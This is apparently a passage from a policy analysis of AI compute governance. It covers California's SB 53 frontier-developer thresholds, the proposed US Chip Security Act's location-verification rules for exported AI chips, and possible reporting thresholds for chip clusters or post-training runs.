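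The law's treatment of people who modify someone else's model will matter more when open models are trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* describes the count of operations as cumulative, which suggests that even a small fine-tune of such a model would produce a frontier model. But the law defines a frontier developer by the computing power that the developer has used or intends to use, so someone who adds only a little might not be one. The most demanding duties, such as publishing a safety framework, apply only to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue.

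The legislature wanted to follow the most advanced systems without burdening smaller companies. It acknowledged the main objection to this approach, that models from smaller companies or from behind the frontier may pose catastrophic risks in future and require further legislation. From January 2027, a state department must review the definitions every year, including whether outsiders can verify who is covered.

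### US bills on chip location

The Chip Security Act would instead track where chips are. *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (Huizenga, 2026), proposed in June, would add a version of the act to the US defence bill. It would make the Commerce Department require a security mechanism for covered AI chips that are exported, re-exported or transferred within a foreign country. The mechanism could be an inspection, a company's attestation or a signal that reveals the chip's location.

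The bill would treat A100s and A800s already sold, if they meet its definition of a covered chip, as follows:

- For chips in the United States, it would impose no requirements.
- Chips abroad would need a mechanism if someone re-exported or transferred them after the rule took effect.
- Chips that stay where they are abroad would not need one. But the department could verify the owner and location of any covered chip that "has been exported" and keep a record of it, and the text doesn't limit this power to future exports.

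The department would struggle to verify A800s that have been in Chinese data centres since 2023. Even a complete record would show only where a cluster is, not what its owner trains on it.

Supporters want the bill mainly to stop smuggling. The Heritage Foundation's *The AI Arms Race Has a Tracking Problem* cites $2.5 billion in smuggled chip sales as evidence that current enforcement is insufficient. The Semiconductor Industry Association called the tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible", but Representative Bill Foster says Nvidia, a member of the association, privately told him it could implement them (Newsroom America, *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts*, 2026). Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, objects that the bill is too weak because inspections are optional and would be periodic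 rather than random, which gives owners time to move chips.

The bill was not yet law in early December 2026. In July, *Chips bills poised for NDAA ride* (Office of Senator Banks, 2026) listed it as one of three chip bills intended for the annual defence act. *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the last lawmaker whose approval was needed agreed on 3 December to attach three such bills.

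### Limits on cluster size or post-training

Governments could instead require owners to report their clusters. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* suggests that companies should report the performance of their largest systems and the total extent of their infrastructure. These reports would include older chips regardless of their source, and a large cluster is harder to hide than a training run.

A register of clusters would need a low threshold to include those discussed here. In BF16 arithmetic, 128 A100s equal about 40 H100s, and 512 equal about 160. A threshold of 1,000 H100s would miss both. Lowering it to 40 would also bring in many university and company clusters that never retrain a large model. The register would still list RSC-1 as a single entry, although that cluster averages 7,200 new jobs a day.

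A separate limit for post-training would address the runs more directly. To include R1-Zero, it would have to be around 10²² operations, about a hundredth of the EU's figure for V3. That is small by current standards. The Commission's guidelines list eight models, most with 600 million to 4 billion parameters, and each took more operations to train than R1-Zero's reinforcement learning. A regulator could hardly detect a run of that size from outside, so the limit would depend on developers reporting their own runs or on inspectors with access to the cluster's records.
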